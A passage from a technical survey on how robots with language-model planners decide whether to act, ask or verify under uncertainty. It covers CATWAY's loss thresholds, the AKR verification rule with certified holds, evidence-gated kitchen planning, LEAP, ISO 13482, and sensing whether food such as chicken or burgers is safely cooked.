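| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Executing an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 20, and asking an unnecessary question carries a penalty of 1. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2, because the person may insist and the robot may then give in. A penalty of 2 is right if the question itself accounts for 1 and the robot would execute one in 20 of the unsafe instructions that people confirm, which adds another 1 (20 × 1/20).

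Suppose the robot is sure that an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and gives "clear" a probability of p. Executing it has an expected loss of 20(1 − p). Asking has an expected loss of p + 2(1 − p). The robot should execute without asking only if:

20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

18(1 − p) < p

p > 18/19

It therefore has to be about 94.7 percent sure that the instruction is clear before carrying it out. It should refuse when p is below 40 percent, and ask when p is between the two thresholds. If the only alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", the threshold for execution drops to about 83 percent, because the mistake is less serious. A robot that is 90 percent sure of an instruction should carry it out if the remaining doubt is about which cup the person meant, but ask if the doubt is about safety.

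Changing the losses moves these thresholds. If the loss for executing an unsafe instruction is 100 instead of 20, the robot needs to be about 99 percent sure (98/99). In another version of the table, Derner adds 1 to the loss for asking in every condition except "ambiguous", which lowers the threshold from 18/19 to 17/19, or about 89.5 percent.

CATWAY gets the probabilities for this rule from a language model's answers. The language model classifies each instruction ten times, then rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in a single answer. A simple statistical model, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, combines these eleven answers into a probability for each condition.

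The ratings are necessary because the ten classifications usually agree. Depending on the model, they were unanimous for 74 to 98 percent of the instructions used for fitting. A system that relies on the votes alone has the same doubt left after every unanimous vote for "clear". If it divides this doubt equally among the other three conditions, it must be more than 25/28 (about 89 percent) sure that an instruction is clear before it can execute it. For two of the six model set-ups, the fitted doubt was slightly too large, so the system asked about every clear instruction.

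### CATWAY's household results

Derner tested CATWAY on 441 further household instructions with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The table shows the average loss per instruction across the six set-ups. Its last column also includes instructions for factory and delivery robots, for a total of 852 decisions about unsafe instructions per method.

| Method | Model answers per decision | Average household loss | Unsafe instructions executed at once |
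|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0 |
| Rule based on KnowNo | 10 | 0.399 | 0 |
| Model sees the losses and chooses | 1 | 0.573 | 4 |
| Model writes a plan without a separate check | 1 | 0.816 | 3 |
| Model chooses without seeing the losses | 1 | 0.827 | 1 |

CATWAY had the lowest household loss, but very little of its advantage came from preventing unsafe actions. Even the model that chose without seeing the losses executed only one unsafe instruction, which adds less than 0.01 to its average at a loss of 20. Most of the improvement must have come from handling other instructions better, especially ambiguous and infeasible ones. The model that saw the losses executed four unsafe instructions and CATWAY executed none, but Derner found that this difference was not significant.

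CATWAY was also more cautious, carrying out 72 percent of clear household instructions without asking, compared with 92 percent for the model that chose without seeing the losses. On the factory and delivery instructions, it did about as well as the rule based on KnowNo, with average losses of 0.052 and 0.053.

These were decisions about written instructions, and no robot carried them out, even in simulation. When CATWAY asked a question, a script supplied the reply. For unsafe instructions, that reply was "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY still executed none of them, but a real person might argue, explain or rephrase the request. The losses are also Derner's own judgement, and a household might choose very different ones.

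### What a person can settle

Questions are most useful for learning what people want or allow, which no sensor can measure. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) sort 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions by the knowledge needed to resolve them. They argue that a robot should always ask about personal preferences, such as whether to pour coffee into a glass mug or a ceramic one, but should ask less often about common sense, such as using a toaster to make toast. It should also limit questions about safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave, though they find obvious questions more acceptable when safety is at stake.

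None of this helps much with a hidden physical fact. "Serve the chicken" can be clear, feasible and permitted while the chicken is raw in the middle. Nothing would prompt CATWAY to ask whether the chicken is cooked unless the scene description mentioned that doubt. KnowNo similarly assumes that its text description fully covers the relevant objects, and Ren and colleagues note that KnowNo does not include people giving the robot information about what it observes.

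A person may still know the answer to a physical question. A mug's owner may remember finishing the coffee, so asking may be easier for the robot than going over to look. But the reply can be wrong, for example if someone assumes the chicken is cooked because its skin is brown. One possible way to handle this, based on Zhang and colleagues' method, is to measure how often people are right about each kind of fact and put those error rates in the observation model.

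A person's permission also doesn't make an action safe. Someone can authorise the robot to heat a bowl, but a metal bowl is still unsafe in the microwave. The robot may need to ask which bowl the person means and then check what it is made of, so it has to recognise which type of uncertainty it has before it chooses a test. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell types of uncertainty apart, and warn that this could lead to unsafe behaviour in safety-critical systems.

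### Costs that the price lists leave out

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 model bases the penalty for a physical test only on the time it takes. Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Sinapov and Zhang, had warned in *Planning Multimodal Exploratory Actions for Online Robot Attribute Learning* (2021) that a failed grasp could break a bottle, but the 2023 model penalizes a failed grasp only for the seconds it takes. The robot can also drop an object as a test, and the penalty depends on how long that takes, not on whether the object is a sponge or a wine glass.

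A designer could add the expected damage to the price of each grasp. Suppose that 5 percent of grasps fail, one failure in ten breaks the object, and the penalty for breaking a bottle is 500 points. The price of each grasp should then rise by 0.05 × 0.10 × 500 = 2.5 points. For an heirloom vase worth 10,000 points, it should rise by 50 points, which is more than twice the price of a press.

Wear is harder to notice because each test adds so little. Pulling a drawer handle once does no harm, but a robot that pulls every handle several times a day may loosen some and will wear out its gripper sooner. Tests can also harm food. Opening the oven to look at a cake lets heat out, and breaking a jar's seal to check the contents shortens the time they will keep.

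The penalty for asking a question should reflect how much it annoys the person. Zhang and colleagues give every question a penalty of 100, no matter how many the robot has already asked that day. Derner gives no penalty for a question about a truly ambiguous instruction and a penalty of 1 for a question about a clear one, which at least separates useful interruptions from needless ones. In their question-answering experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty to messages up to a set number of words and an increasing penalty beyond that. None of these penalties depends on whether the person is asleep or on the phone, and none is based on measurements of how much real users mind being interrupted.

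A test may put people near the robot at risk without benefiting them. Lifting a pan of soup to weigh it takes about as long beside a child as in an empty kitchen, so a penalty measured in seconds doesn't reflect the danger to the child. Curtis and colleagues partly accounted for this kind of risk with a robot arm that sometimes waited for a person's hand to move away.

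## Should an irreversible action require proof?

A robot that weighs every action by its expected loss will sometimes take an irreversible action while it is still uncertain. If the reward was large enough, the robot in the last section would throw away a cup without checking it, even though it was only 80 percent sure the cup was empty. A stricter designer could forbid irreversible actions until the robot has verified every precondition, whatever the reward.

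Weighing losses lets a robot skip pointless tests, such as probing chicken that is almost certainly cooked. But the calculation depends on probabilities and losses that are often guesses. The strict rule of requiring proof needs neither, and a badly chosen reward can't override it. An engineer can also check that a robot follows the rule without understanding how its planner works, which matters when the planner is a language model.

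### A rule designed for the Moon

Huang and colleagues worked out a strict rule for a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. In their main example, a power module has failed and the spare is broken. The only working modules are in live units, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon. A language model plans the repair, and separate software decides which of its proposed actions the rover may carry out.

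The software needs a definition of "irreversible". Let s be the state before an action, and s′ any different state that the action can lead to. The action is irreversible if, for every s in which its preconditions hold:

s ∉ Reach(s′)

Reach(s′) is the set of states the robot can get to from s′ using reversible actions that work as intended. An action that takes the robot from s to s′ is irreversible if s is not in Reach(s′), because the robot then has no way back. The rover's two irreversible actions are removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks into place.

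The rule, called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), records each fact as known true, known false or undecided, and treats the two kinds of action differently:

- The robot may take a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false.
- The robot may take an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true.

The rover can reach for a spare part on the shelf named in the inventory without first checking that the part is there, because it loses only some time if the shelf is empty. If such an attempt fails, the rover must check the facts it assumed before relying on them again. But before it hands over cargo, it must know that it has the right item and that the destination is free.

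When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, AKR looks for the cheapest set of checks that settles all of them:

minimise c(σ₁) + … + c(σₖ)

Each σ is a check and c is the time it takes. Together, the checks must cover every undecided precondition, and each must start before its deadline. Suppose a robot may shred a letter only if the owner doesn't need it and no paper clip is attached. Asking the owner takes 30 seconds, and looking for a clip takes 5. If the owner is leaving in 32 seconds, the robot must ask first, because looking first would leave too little time for the question. If the owner also knows whether there is a clip, the robot can learn both facts from one question and doesn't need to look.

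If no set of checks can determine in time whether the preconditions are met, the robot stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. An ordinary halt may mean only that the robot has run out of instructions, but in a certified hold the robot identifies the blocked action and provides a proof that no policy requiring verification could take it during the rest of the mission. In one run, the planner proposed asking Earth for permission 723.5 seconds into the mission, but the request had to be sent by 616.5 seconds for Earth to answer in time. The rover held a tenth of a second after the proposal, without sending the request.

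### What the theorems guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about safety, cost and completion.

The safety theorem guarantees that the robot never takes an irreversible action with a false precondition, however bad the planner or the inventory. It assumes that the robot's trusted starting facts are true, that every conclusive measurement is correct, and that actions change only what their descriptions list. It also assumes that other facts change by themselves only if the robot monitors them, and never between its last reading and its next action. The proof is that the robot's record starts out correct and only correct measurements, not the planner, can change it, so any precondition marked true is true.

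The cost theorem gives a minimum time that any policy must spend determining whether the open preconditions hold before an irreversible action, if the policy requires verification and decides only from the clock and this record. AKR takes exactly this minimum time unless a physical action, such as moving an object, could settle whether one of the preconditions holds. The theorem doesn't compare AKR with a policy that accepts a small risk to save time.

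The completion theorem says that every run eventually ends with either a verified goal or a certified hold. It needs stronger assumptions:

- A workable plan always exists, and the planner always finds one.
- The robot can reach every check whose deadline hasn't passed by using only reversible actions.
- Every fact has a check without a deadline, except for permission from Earth and the facts that the robot monitors continuously.
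- Every action has some chance of working fully and some chance of producing conclusive evidence.

If no action fails and all evidence is conclusive, the run ends within 4F + 2S + X + 2 rounds of planning, where F is the number of facts, S the number of checks and X the maximum number of outside changes. For the delivery missions, which track 368 facts, the limit is 1,572 rounds. This limit is very loose, since the longest of 1,000 simulated trials took 25 rounds. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will always find a workable plan, so completion in practice depends on how good the model is.

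### How the rule performed

Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two simpler rules. One is to check every precondition before every action, as Bonet and Geffner's planner does. The other is to act on any assumption not known to be false. The tests used no physical rover. They included fast simulated trials with a conventional planner and slower runs in a physics simulation, where a language model planned for the rover.

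In 21,000 fast trials with correct observations, AKR never took a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible action with a false precondition. The rule that acts on assumptions took a hazardous action in 7 percent of trials. Some trials were deliberately harsh. Either every inventory entry was false, or every plan for an irreversible action was altered to put that action first or remove the checks before it. The safety theorem guarantees zero hazardous actions when observations are correct, so AKR's result mainly confirms that the software implements the rule properly.

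Under the other rule, the robot took hazardous actions in 2,033 of the main trials. It had never checked the false precondition in 1,405 of these, and had checked it without a conclusive result in 616. Only 12 resulted from a false inventory entry. Most of the danger therefore came from missing information, which requiring verification catches.

The physics simulation included 27 runs of each rule across nine missions. The time ratio in the table is a run's time divided by the time of the fastest successful run on the same mission.

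| | AKR | Check everything | Act on assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median time ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

Checks before irreversible actions took 39.9 seconds in total under both AKR and the rule that checks everything. The additional checks before reversible actions took only 68.6 seconds across all 27 runs, too little to explain the difference in the time ratios. The robot lost more time on the physical actions around those checks.

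A robot that must check everything before acting can also get stuck. In 319 of the fast trials, the rover didn't know whether its gripper was empty or what it was holding. It needed an empty gripper to inspect a shelf, but couldn't put anything down until it had verified that the shelf was free. A kitchen robot with a full hand and an unseen counter could have the same problem. AKR avoids this by letting the robot try to put the object down.

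AKR can still be slow if its planner schedules a check too late. In one delivery, the inventory had mixed up the locations of three items. Reading a label takes 5.7 seconds but requires an empty gripper, and the rover had already picked up the cargo. Putting it down, reading the label and picking it up again took about eight minutes. The median run took 1,177 seconds, compared with 412 under the rule that acts on assumptions.

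In 58 AKR runs in the physics simulation, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times in normal operation, and the experimenters inserted four more proposals of this kind. AKR blocked all 23. In 36 runs, the rule that acts on assumptions allowed all 21 such actions, of which 8 were hazardous. Six times, the rover handed over cargo at an occupied stand and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't retrieve it. AKR's strict rule therefore helped with completion as well as safety. The rover finished 5 of 7 runs of that delivery under the strict rule, compared with 2 of 9 under the rule that acts on assumptions.

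### When the observations are wrong

The safety theorem no longer applies if a sensor can be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of sensor errors by giving every reading in the fast trials a fixed chance of being reversed. AKR took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1 to 2 percent. It took hazardous actions in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5 percent and 4 of 1,000 at 10 percent. Even with perfect readings and a correct inventory, the rule that acts on assumptions took hazardous actions in about 79 of every 1,000 trials.

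Hazardous actions stay rare because most wrong readings do no harm. A wrong reading is dangerous only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true. In the physics simulation, 0.72 percent of readings were wrong, well within the range that produced no hazardous actions. But the camera check of whether the gripper held something was wrong 4.69 percent of the time, compared with 0.57 percent for reading a shelf label.

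The errors in the fast trials were also independent of one another. In a kitchen, the same steam or glare could distort several readings in a row, so the robot could check repeatedly and get the same wrong result.

### Gathering evidence before cooking

In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) applied a looser version of the strict rule to a simulated kitchen. A two-armed robot restricted to its left arm has to make chicken soup, but the ingredients are behind closed doors. It first gathers evidence using only permitted actions, such as opening doors and picking up objects. It may not cook, sprinkle or heat anything at this stage.

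A vision-language model then processes pictures of what the robot has found and selects whether the robot will proceed to cooking, gather more evidence or halt. If the robot proceeds, the forbidden actions become available. If it later can't find a feasible movement, it returns to gathering evidence.

Tanaka and colleagues compared this evidence gate with a planner that had no separate search phase, and with the same planner given added instructions to explore and to halt if the task was impossible. In the first scenario, the person asks for soup with salt and pepper, and both are in the kitchen. In the second, the person asks only for chicken soup, but the recipe still counts as complete only if the robot adds salt and pepper. In the third, the person also asks for carrot, and there isn't any. The robot should halt, but only after looking in the fridge, both sides of the cabinet and the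 pot. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Scenario and measure | Model | Planner alone | Told to explore and halt | Evidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt and pepper requested: recipe completed | GPT-5.5 | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Only chicken soup requested: recipe completed | GPT-5.5 | 15% | 55% | 95% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 5% | 35% |
| Carrot requested but absent: halted after a full search | GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 15% | 95% |
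| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not tested | 25% | 80% |

The gate rarely stopped the robot when the task was possible. With GPT-5.5, it did so in 1 of 20 runs in the first scenario and none in the second, and with Gemini it never did in either. The planner with added instructions made this mistake only with Gemini, once in the first scenario and three times in the second.

The gains in the first scenario are small for a sample of only 20 runs. With the gate, the robot completed each of the chicken, water, salt and pepper steps in 90 to 100 percent of runs, but turned on the heat under a properly filled pot in only 80 percent with GPT-5.5 and 85 percent with Gemini. The gains are much clearer in the second scenario, where success depended on finding the seasonings. With GPT-5.5 and the gate, the robot added both salt and pepper in every run. With Gemini, it added salt in 75 percent of runs but pepper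 in only 40 percent. It usually opened the left side of the cabinet first, found the salt, and sometimes never looked on the right, where the pepper was.

In the third scenario, the gate also led the robot to attempt far fewer steps involving a carrot that didn't exist. The average fell from 4.95 attempted steps per run to zero with GPT-5.5, and from 3.55 to 0.35 with Gemini.

These results show that a separate search phase makes a robot more likely to search before cooking. They are weaker evidence that it prevents irreversible mistakes, which Tanaka and colleagues didn't measure. The gate relies on a model's judgement that the recipe is feasible and doesn't verify the preconditions of each action. The simulation also assumed that the robot recognised every visible object correctly, and it counted the heating step as complete once the burner was on under a pot of chicken and water. The robot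 therefore never had to check whether the chicken was cooked.

The scoring in the second scenario even rewards the robot for adding pepper to chicken soup without verifying that the person wants it. Someone who asks for chicken soup may not want pepper, and the robot can't take it out again. Finding pepper in the cabinet proves only that the robot can add it, so the robot would have to ask whether it should.

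### The strict rule in a home

A household robot can't require proof before every irreversible action, because its noisy sensors never give it certainty. Even after a probe indicates that the chicken is cooked, there is a small chance that the meat is raw. A robot that required certainty would never serve chicken, so a designer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

AKR counts any conclusive reading as proof, so it is only as reliable as the sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot takes 20 irreversible actions a day, that 2 percent of them would have a false precondition, and that its checks miss 5 percent of these. The robot would make about 146 irreversible mistakes a year without checks and about 7 with them.

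A designer could instead set a maximum probability of error, but the right maximum depends on the losses involved. If acting does no harm when the precondition is true, the maximum is the loss from holding divided by the loss from a mistake, as with the threshold for cooking the chicken longer. If holding loses 10 points and a mistake loses 10,000, the robot should be more than 99.9 percent sure before it acts. If a mistake loses only 100 points, 90 percent is enough, and demanding 99.9 percent would waste time. The strict rule is therefore a reasonable approximation to weighing losses when a mistake would be far worse than a delay.

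Many household actions are only partly reversible. A robot can wipe up spilled water, but red wine may leave a faint stain on a carpet, and adding water to oversalted soup weakens its other flavours. Huang and colleagues' definition does not include degrees of reversibility. Under it, whether an action is reversible also depends on which facts the robot records. A robot that records only that a mug is on the table can undo a push by moving the mug back, but if it also records scratches, the same push may be irreversible.

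The definition considers only what happens when an action works as intended. Picking up a wine glass counts as reversible because the robot can put it down again, even though the robot can't repair the glass if it drops and breaks it. The rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts to pick up or place them, and five AKR runs failed because an item landed where the rover couldn't pick it up. None of these drops counted as a hazardous action. A designer could list every grasp of a fragile object as irreversible, but the extra verification would remove much of AKR's speed advantage over checking everything.

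Holding can do harm too. Suppose a robot may drain a pan of pasta only after verifying that the pasta is cooked, but it has no way to check. AKR would end the run in a certified hold. The certificate proves that the robot couldn't drain the pasta under the rule, but not that stopping is safe. If the robot stops with the burner on, the pan will boil dry and could start a fire. The rule lets the robot turn off the burner, because that is reversible, but the designer has to make turning it off part of holding.

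*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding such problems. Engineers use it to look for dangerous omissions as well as dangerous commands, including commands that come too late or last too long. In the pasta example, they would ask what happens if the robot never gives the command to turn off the burner.

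Sometimes the action that prevents harm is irreversible. Spraying a pan with a fire extinguisher ruins dinner, but a robot that is 90 percent sure it sees flames and not steam should spray without waiting for proof. Letting a fire spread would do so much more harm than ruining dinner that the robot should act even with considerable doubt.

A sensible compromise is to use the strict rule for a short list of actions that have severe consequences, are clearly irreversible and can safely be postponed, such as shredding a document or throwing away medicine. For each one, the designer would set a maximum probability of error and specify how the robot should stop safely. For all other actions, including those in emergencies, the robot could weigh the possible losses.

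### Choosing an action that is safe either way

A robot doesn't need to resolve a doubt if it can find an action that is safe whatever the answer, such as carrying every drink upright. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for such actions.

In LEAP, a language model writes down the conditions that any valid action must meet, such as keeping a firm grip and staying within the arm's limits. It writes them in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Quantities that the robot can't measure exactly enter as ranges, such as a cup with a mass of 0.32 to 0.40 kilograms. Each combination of possible values is a scene θ, and F(θ) is the set of actions that would be valid in that scene. The actions that are valid in every possible scene are:

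F_robust = ⋂ F(θ), taken over every scene θ that the ranges allow

A solver proposes an action, and a verifier calculates a lower limit on the margin by which it meets each condition across all the ranges, allowing for small errors in the arm's movement. If the action meets every condition even at these limits, LEAP certifies it. The calculation is cautious, so an action that fails the check might still have worked.

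Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a transparent cup. When the cup is empty, the robot can hold it by the rim, the handle or the side. Water doubles the estimated mass. A rim grasp would then need to reach 26 millimetres down instead of 13, and a handle grasp would need 43 millimetres of contact on a bar only 23 millimetres long. Only the side grasp still works. LEAP handled the empty and full cups as separate cases, but a robot that couldn't tell whether the cup was full could hold it by the side without testing it first.

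The demonstration on a real arm was only partly automatic. An operator chose the grasps for the empty cup and set a 6-centimetre lift for the full one after Lean had checked a lift of only 3 centimetres. In a separate real-robot experiment, LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts to put a ball in a bowl and the bowl on a plate, while GPT-6 Astra completed 5 when it controlled the arm directly.

A certificate doesn't guarantee success in the real world because it covers only the conditions in the Lean program. It doesn't establish that the true scene lies within the robot's ranges, that the arm follows its commands or that objects behave as the physical model predicts. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, LEAP carried out only certified plans and succeeded in 73.8 percent of 420 attempts, with refusals to act counted as failures. On LIBERO-PRO, another simulated benchmark, it succeeded 61.5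 percent of the time on its first attempt and 95 percent when it could make one new plan, which might not be possible after an irreversible mistake.

Finding an action that is safe in every scene gets harder as the ranges widen. If a pan might weigh anything from 1 to 10 kilograms, perhaps no grasp is both strong enough for the heaviest pan and gentle enough for the lightest. In that case, LEAP's language model gathers more evidence or revises its description of the task. An action that is safe in every case, such as cooking every piece of chicken for ten extra minutes, may also be worse in most of them.

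### What ISO 13482 requires

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. Its first edition (ISO, 2014) covers robots that help with household tasks, assist people's movements or carry people. The second edition, which will replace it, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. *Physical AI*, from October 2026, still refers to the 2014 edition and notes that the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and the hazards its makers identify.

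One clause in the ISO (2014) edition covers "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". According to *Robots at your service*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, manufacturers should include such mistakes in their risk assessments. They must reduce the chance of a wrong decision and minimise the risk of injury if the robot makes one. For example, a robot that carries people should make sure its passenger is properly seated before moving.

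This example is much like verifying a precondition, but BSI doesn't describe a general rule that robots must verify every precondition before an irreversible action. The standard's stated aim is to eliminate risks or reduce them to an acceptable level, which is closer to weighing losses than to requiring proof. The standard also focuses mainly on injuries to people, so it may not cover mistakes such as shredding the wrong letter.

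The draft second edition from ISO (2024) keeps a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, with subsections on safe design, protective measures, information for users, and verification and validation. Verification here means that the manufacturer checks the design, not that the robot checks a fact before each action. A companion report, BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1*, describes ways to test how reliable a robot's autonomous decisions are. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) found that most standards at the time contained little, if anything, about autonomy or uncertainty.

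Compliance with ISO 13482 is voluntary, but BSI notes that after a serious incident, a court could use the standard as a benchmark of good practice, even if the manufacturer never claimed to follow it.

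## Can a robot test whether food is done?

Before serving chicken, a robot needs to know how hot the inside of the meat got and for how long, because these determine whether bacteria survive. Looking at the meat with a camera is easier but doesn't measure its internal temperature. *Review of Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment in Poultry Meat* gives the time needed to kill 90 percent of the *Salmonella* in chicken as about 6 seconds at 70 °C and 24 minutes at 55 °C. Killing 99.999 percent takes five times as long, or about half a minute at 70 °C and two hours at 55 °C.

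The US government's chart *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature* sets a minimum for the inside of most foods:

| Food | Minimum internal temperature |
|---|---|
| Chicken, turkey and other poultry | 74 °C (165 °F) |
| Minced meat and sausages | 71 °C (160 °F) |
| Egg dishes such as quiche | 71 °C (160 °F) |
| Steaks, chops and roasts | 63 °C (145 °F), then 3 minutes' rest |
| Fish | 63 °C (145 °F), or until the flesh is no longer translucent and separates easily |

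For a few foods, the chart lists only visual signs. Prawns are ready when their flesh is opaque and mussels when their shells open, and a camera could check both. For meat, the chart recommends a thermometer every time.

### Why brown meat can be unsafe

In *Premature Browning of Cooked Ground Beef* (1998), the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) investigated how often minced beef turns brown too early. Researchers bought beef from shops in nine places across the country, cooked patties to set temperatures, cut them in half and compared the colour inside with a photographic guide.

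More than a quarter of the patties made from fresh meat were already brown or nearly brown at 66 °C, about five degrees below the safe minimum of 71 °C. When the researchers froze the meat in its package and thawed it overnight in a refrigerator, the share rose to as much as two thirds. But nearly half of all patties still had some pink in them at 71 °C, and almost a fifth did at 79 °C.

A robot would learn little about whether a patty is done from seeing a brown centre. Suppose it considers a fresh patty equally likely to be at 66 °C (undercooked) or 71 °C (done). If a quarter of patties are brown at the lower temperature and half at the higher one, seeing brown reduces the chance that this patty is undercooked only from 50 to 33 percent.

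Beef can brown early because its red pigment also turns brown during storage. FSIS's *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness* reports that some patties look well done at only 55 °C. The problem can get worse if the robot waits before photographing a burger, because burgers keep browning after they leave the heat. The USDA's Agricultural Research Service (ARS) found that beef cooked to 57 °C and left for about four minutes looked the same as beef cooked to 71 °C.

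Chicken is also hard to judge by colour or texture. In *Cooking chicken at home* (2020), Langsrud, Sørheim and colleagues injected chicken breasts with *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* and cooked them to different temperatures. The meat changed colour below 60 °C, when more than one in a thousand of the bacteria were still alive. Its texture did not show how many had died.

These results are also evidence against cutting the chicken open to judge it by eye. *Extreme Heat Resistance of Food Borne Pathogens* notes that people who cut into chicken breast to check its colour and texture often end up with undercooked meat. A robot that did the same would damage an intact piece of chicken and get only weak evidence. Instead of relying on appearance, it could point an infrared thermometer at the freshly cut surface, as Langsrud and colleagues did to confirm their readings.

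Most home cooks judge doneness by eye. Langsrud and colleagues watched people cook chicken in 75 European households, and only one person used a thermometer. In their survey of 3,969 households, about half checked the colour inside. A robot that learns to cook from human demonstrations could easily learn to do the same.

### Safe to eat and cooked as desired

FSIS distinguishes safety from "doneness", which it defines as the state a person wants the food to reach, including its texture, appearance and juiciness. A burger can turn brown by 60 °C, before it is safe to eat, or still be pink at 71 °C, when it is safe.

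A robot that records only whether a burger is "cooked", and judges this by colour, may serve a brown one that is too cool in the middle or dry out a safe one trying to get rid of the last trace of pink. It would do better to record safety and doneness separately. A thermometer can show whether the burger is hot enough to be safe, while a camera, a fork or a question to the diner can help the robot cook it the way the diner likes.

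The robot should also treat the two facts differently. If a chicken breast is safe but paler than the diner would like, the robot can offer it anyway or brown it for another minute. If the breast is brown but the robot doesn't know its temperature, the robot shouldn't serve it just because the diner likes the colour.

### What cooking robots have measured

Researchers have mostly used cameras to judge how food is cooking. In *Recognition of Heat-Induced Food State Changes* (2023), Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. To detect boiling, their system compared each picture with "boiling and bubbling water" and "not boiling liquid water". A person marked the moment of change in one recording, and the researchers used the score at that moment as the threshold for new recordings.

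The table shows how far the system's timing differed from a person's judgement. Kanazawa and colleagues tried pictures of the whole pan and pictures cropped to its contents, at the same heat as the original recording and at a different heat.

| Change | Whole pan, same heat | Whole pan, different heat | Contents only, same heat | Contents only, different heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils | 1.6 s | 6.5 s | 51.4 s | 48.9 s |
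| Butter melts | 12.6 s | 0.9 s | 5.0 s | 22.9 s |
| Onions brown | 0 s | 0 s | 113.4 s | 107.6 s |
| Egg sets | Unreliable | Worked | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The perfect scores for onions are less impressive than they look, because the robot photographed the onions only when it paused stirring, which gave the system few moments to choose from. The system did worst on the egg, the most important case for safety because undercooked egg can make someone ill.

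The same group later built a robot that cooks from written recipes (Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues, 2024, *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition*). GPT-4 turned each recipe into a list of cooking steps, and a conventional planner added actions the recipe left out, such as picking up the bowl before pouring from it. The robot decided when a step was finished using a small classifier, trained on CLIP's descriptions of pictures from before and after a person judged that the food had changed.

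After training on three recordings of each change, the classifier detected boiling water 1.1 seconds early, melted butter 3.8 seconds late and a cooked egg 6.7 seconds early. Each figure comes from a single test recording, so another egg could give a very different result. In a preliminary test with less training data, the error for the egg was 19.5 seconds when the camera image showed only the contents of the pan and 66 seconds when it showed the whole pan.

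The group then ran the complete system on a PR2, which fried an egg in butter. The robot judged the egg cooked as soon as it began checking. Kanazawa and colleagues explain that the pan was already hot when the egg went in, and that the robot had taken some time to put the bowl down. The egg held together when they moved it to a plate, and they ate it. In a second recipe, the robot seems to have judged that the butter had melted while some of it was still solid.

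The robot ended a heating step as soon as the classifier labelled one picture as changed. Over a long cooking time, a false "cooked" label is therefore quite likely to end the step too early. If the classifier mislabels one raw picture in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a robot that checks ten pictures a second has about a 53 percent chance of stopping too early during 75 seconds of cooking. Requiring several "cooked" labels in a row would help only against independent errors.

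Current vision-language models are much stronger than CLIP and would probably recognise a set egg more reliably. But the target in both studies was when a person thought the food looked ready, so even a model that matched it perfectly would make the same mistakes people make when they judge burgers by their brown colour. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest adding touch, smell and temperature sensing.

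A robot can also learn about food from how it resists a utensil. In *Realtime Motion Generation with Active Perception Using Attention Mechanism for Cooking Robot*, Saito, Hiramoto and colleagues (2023) taught a humanoid robot to scramble eggs, using 32 demonstrations in which people controlled its arm. The robot combined camera images with touch and the forces in its joints. It relied more on force when its arm blocked the view, and switched from broad stirring to flipping and splitting as the egg hardened.

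A trial counted as successful if the egg had no raw parts, no burned parts and no lumps larger than 15 centimetres. The robot succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with ingredients it had trained on and 47 of 60 with new ones, such as cheese and spinach. None of the recorded failures was for raw egg, but the standard for success didn't include a temperature. When the robot replayed the movements from a demonstration without responding to the egg, it left some parts raw and burned others, so responding to the egg helped.

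The University of Cambridge's *Taste of the future* describes a robot arm that samples food with a saltiness sensor. Researchers prepared nine versions of scrambled eggs with tomatoes, varying the amounts of salt and tomato. The robot dipped the sensor into each dish at points on a grid and got a reading within a few seconds. The researchers then blended the food to imitate chewing and had the robot repeat the measurements, for three stages in all. This method assessed saltiness better than methods that take one reading from a fully blended sample.

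The probe measures salt, which affects whether the eggs taste right. It doesn't measure whether they are safe, but taking readings at several points would also be useful for temperature, since one part of a dish can be much cooler than the rest. Blending a portion would be less useful in a kitchen, because the robot couldn't serve it as scrambled eggs.

### Testing food with a fork

Robots that feed people with limited arm movement have made more use of touch. In *Learning Visuo-Haptic Skewering Strategies for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Sundaresan, Belkhale and Sadigh (2022) built a robot that touches a piece of food with a fork before picking it up. Raw and boiled carrot can look alike, but a hard piece needs a forceful vertical push, while a soft one may break or slip off unless the fork goes in at an angle.

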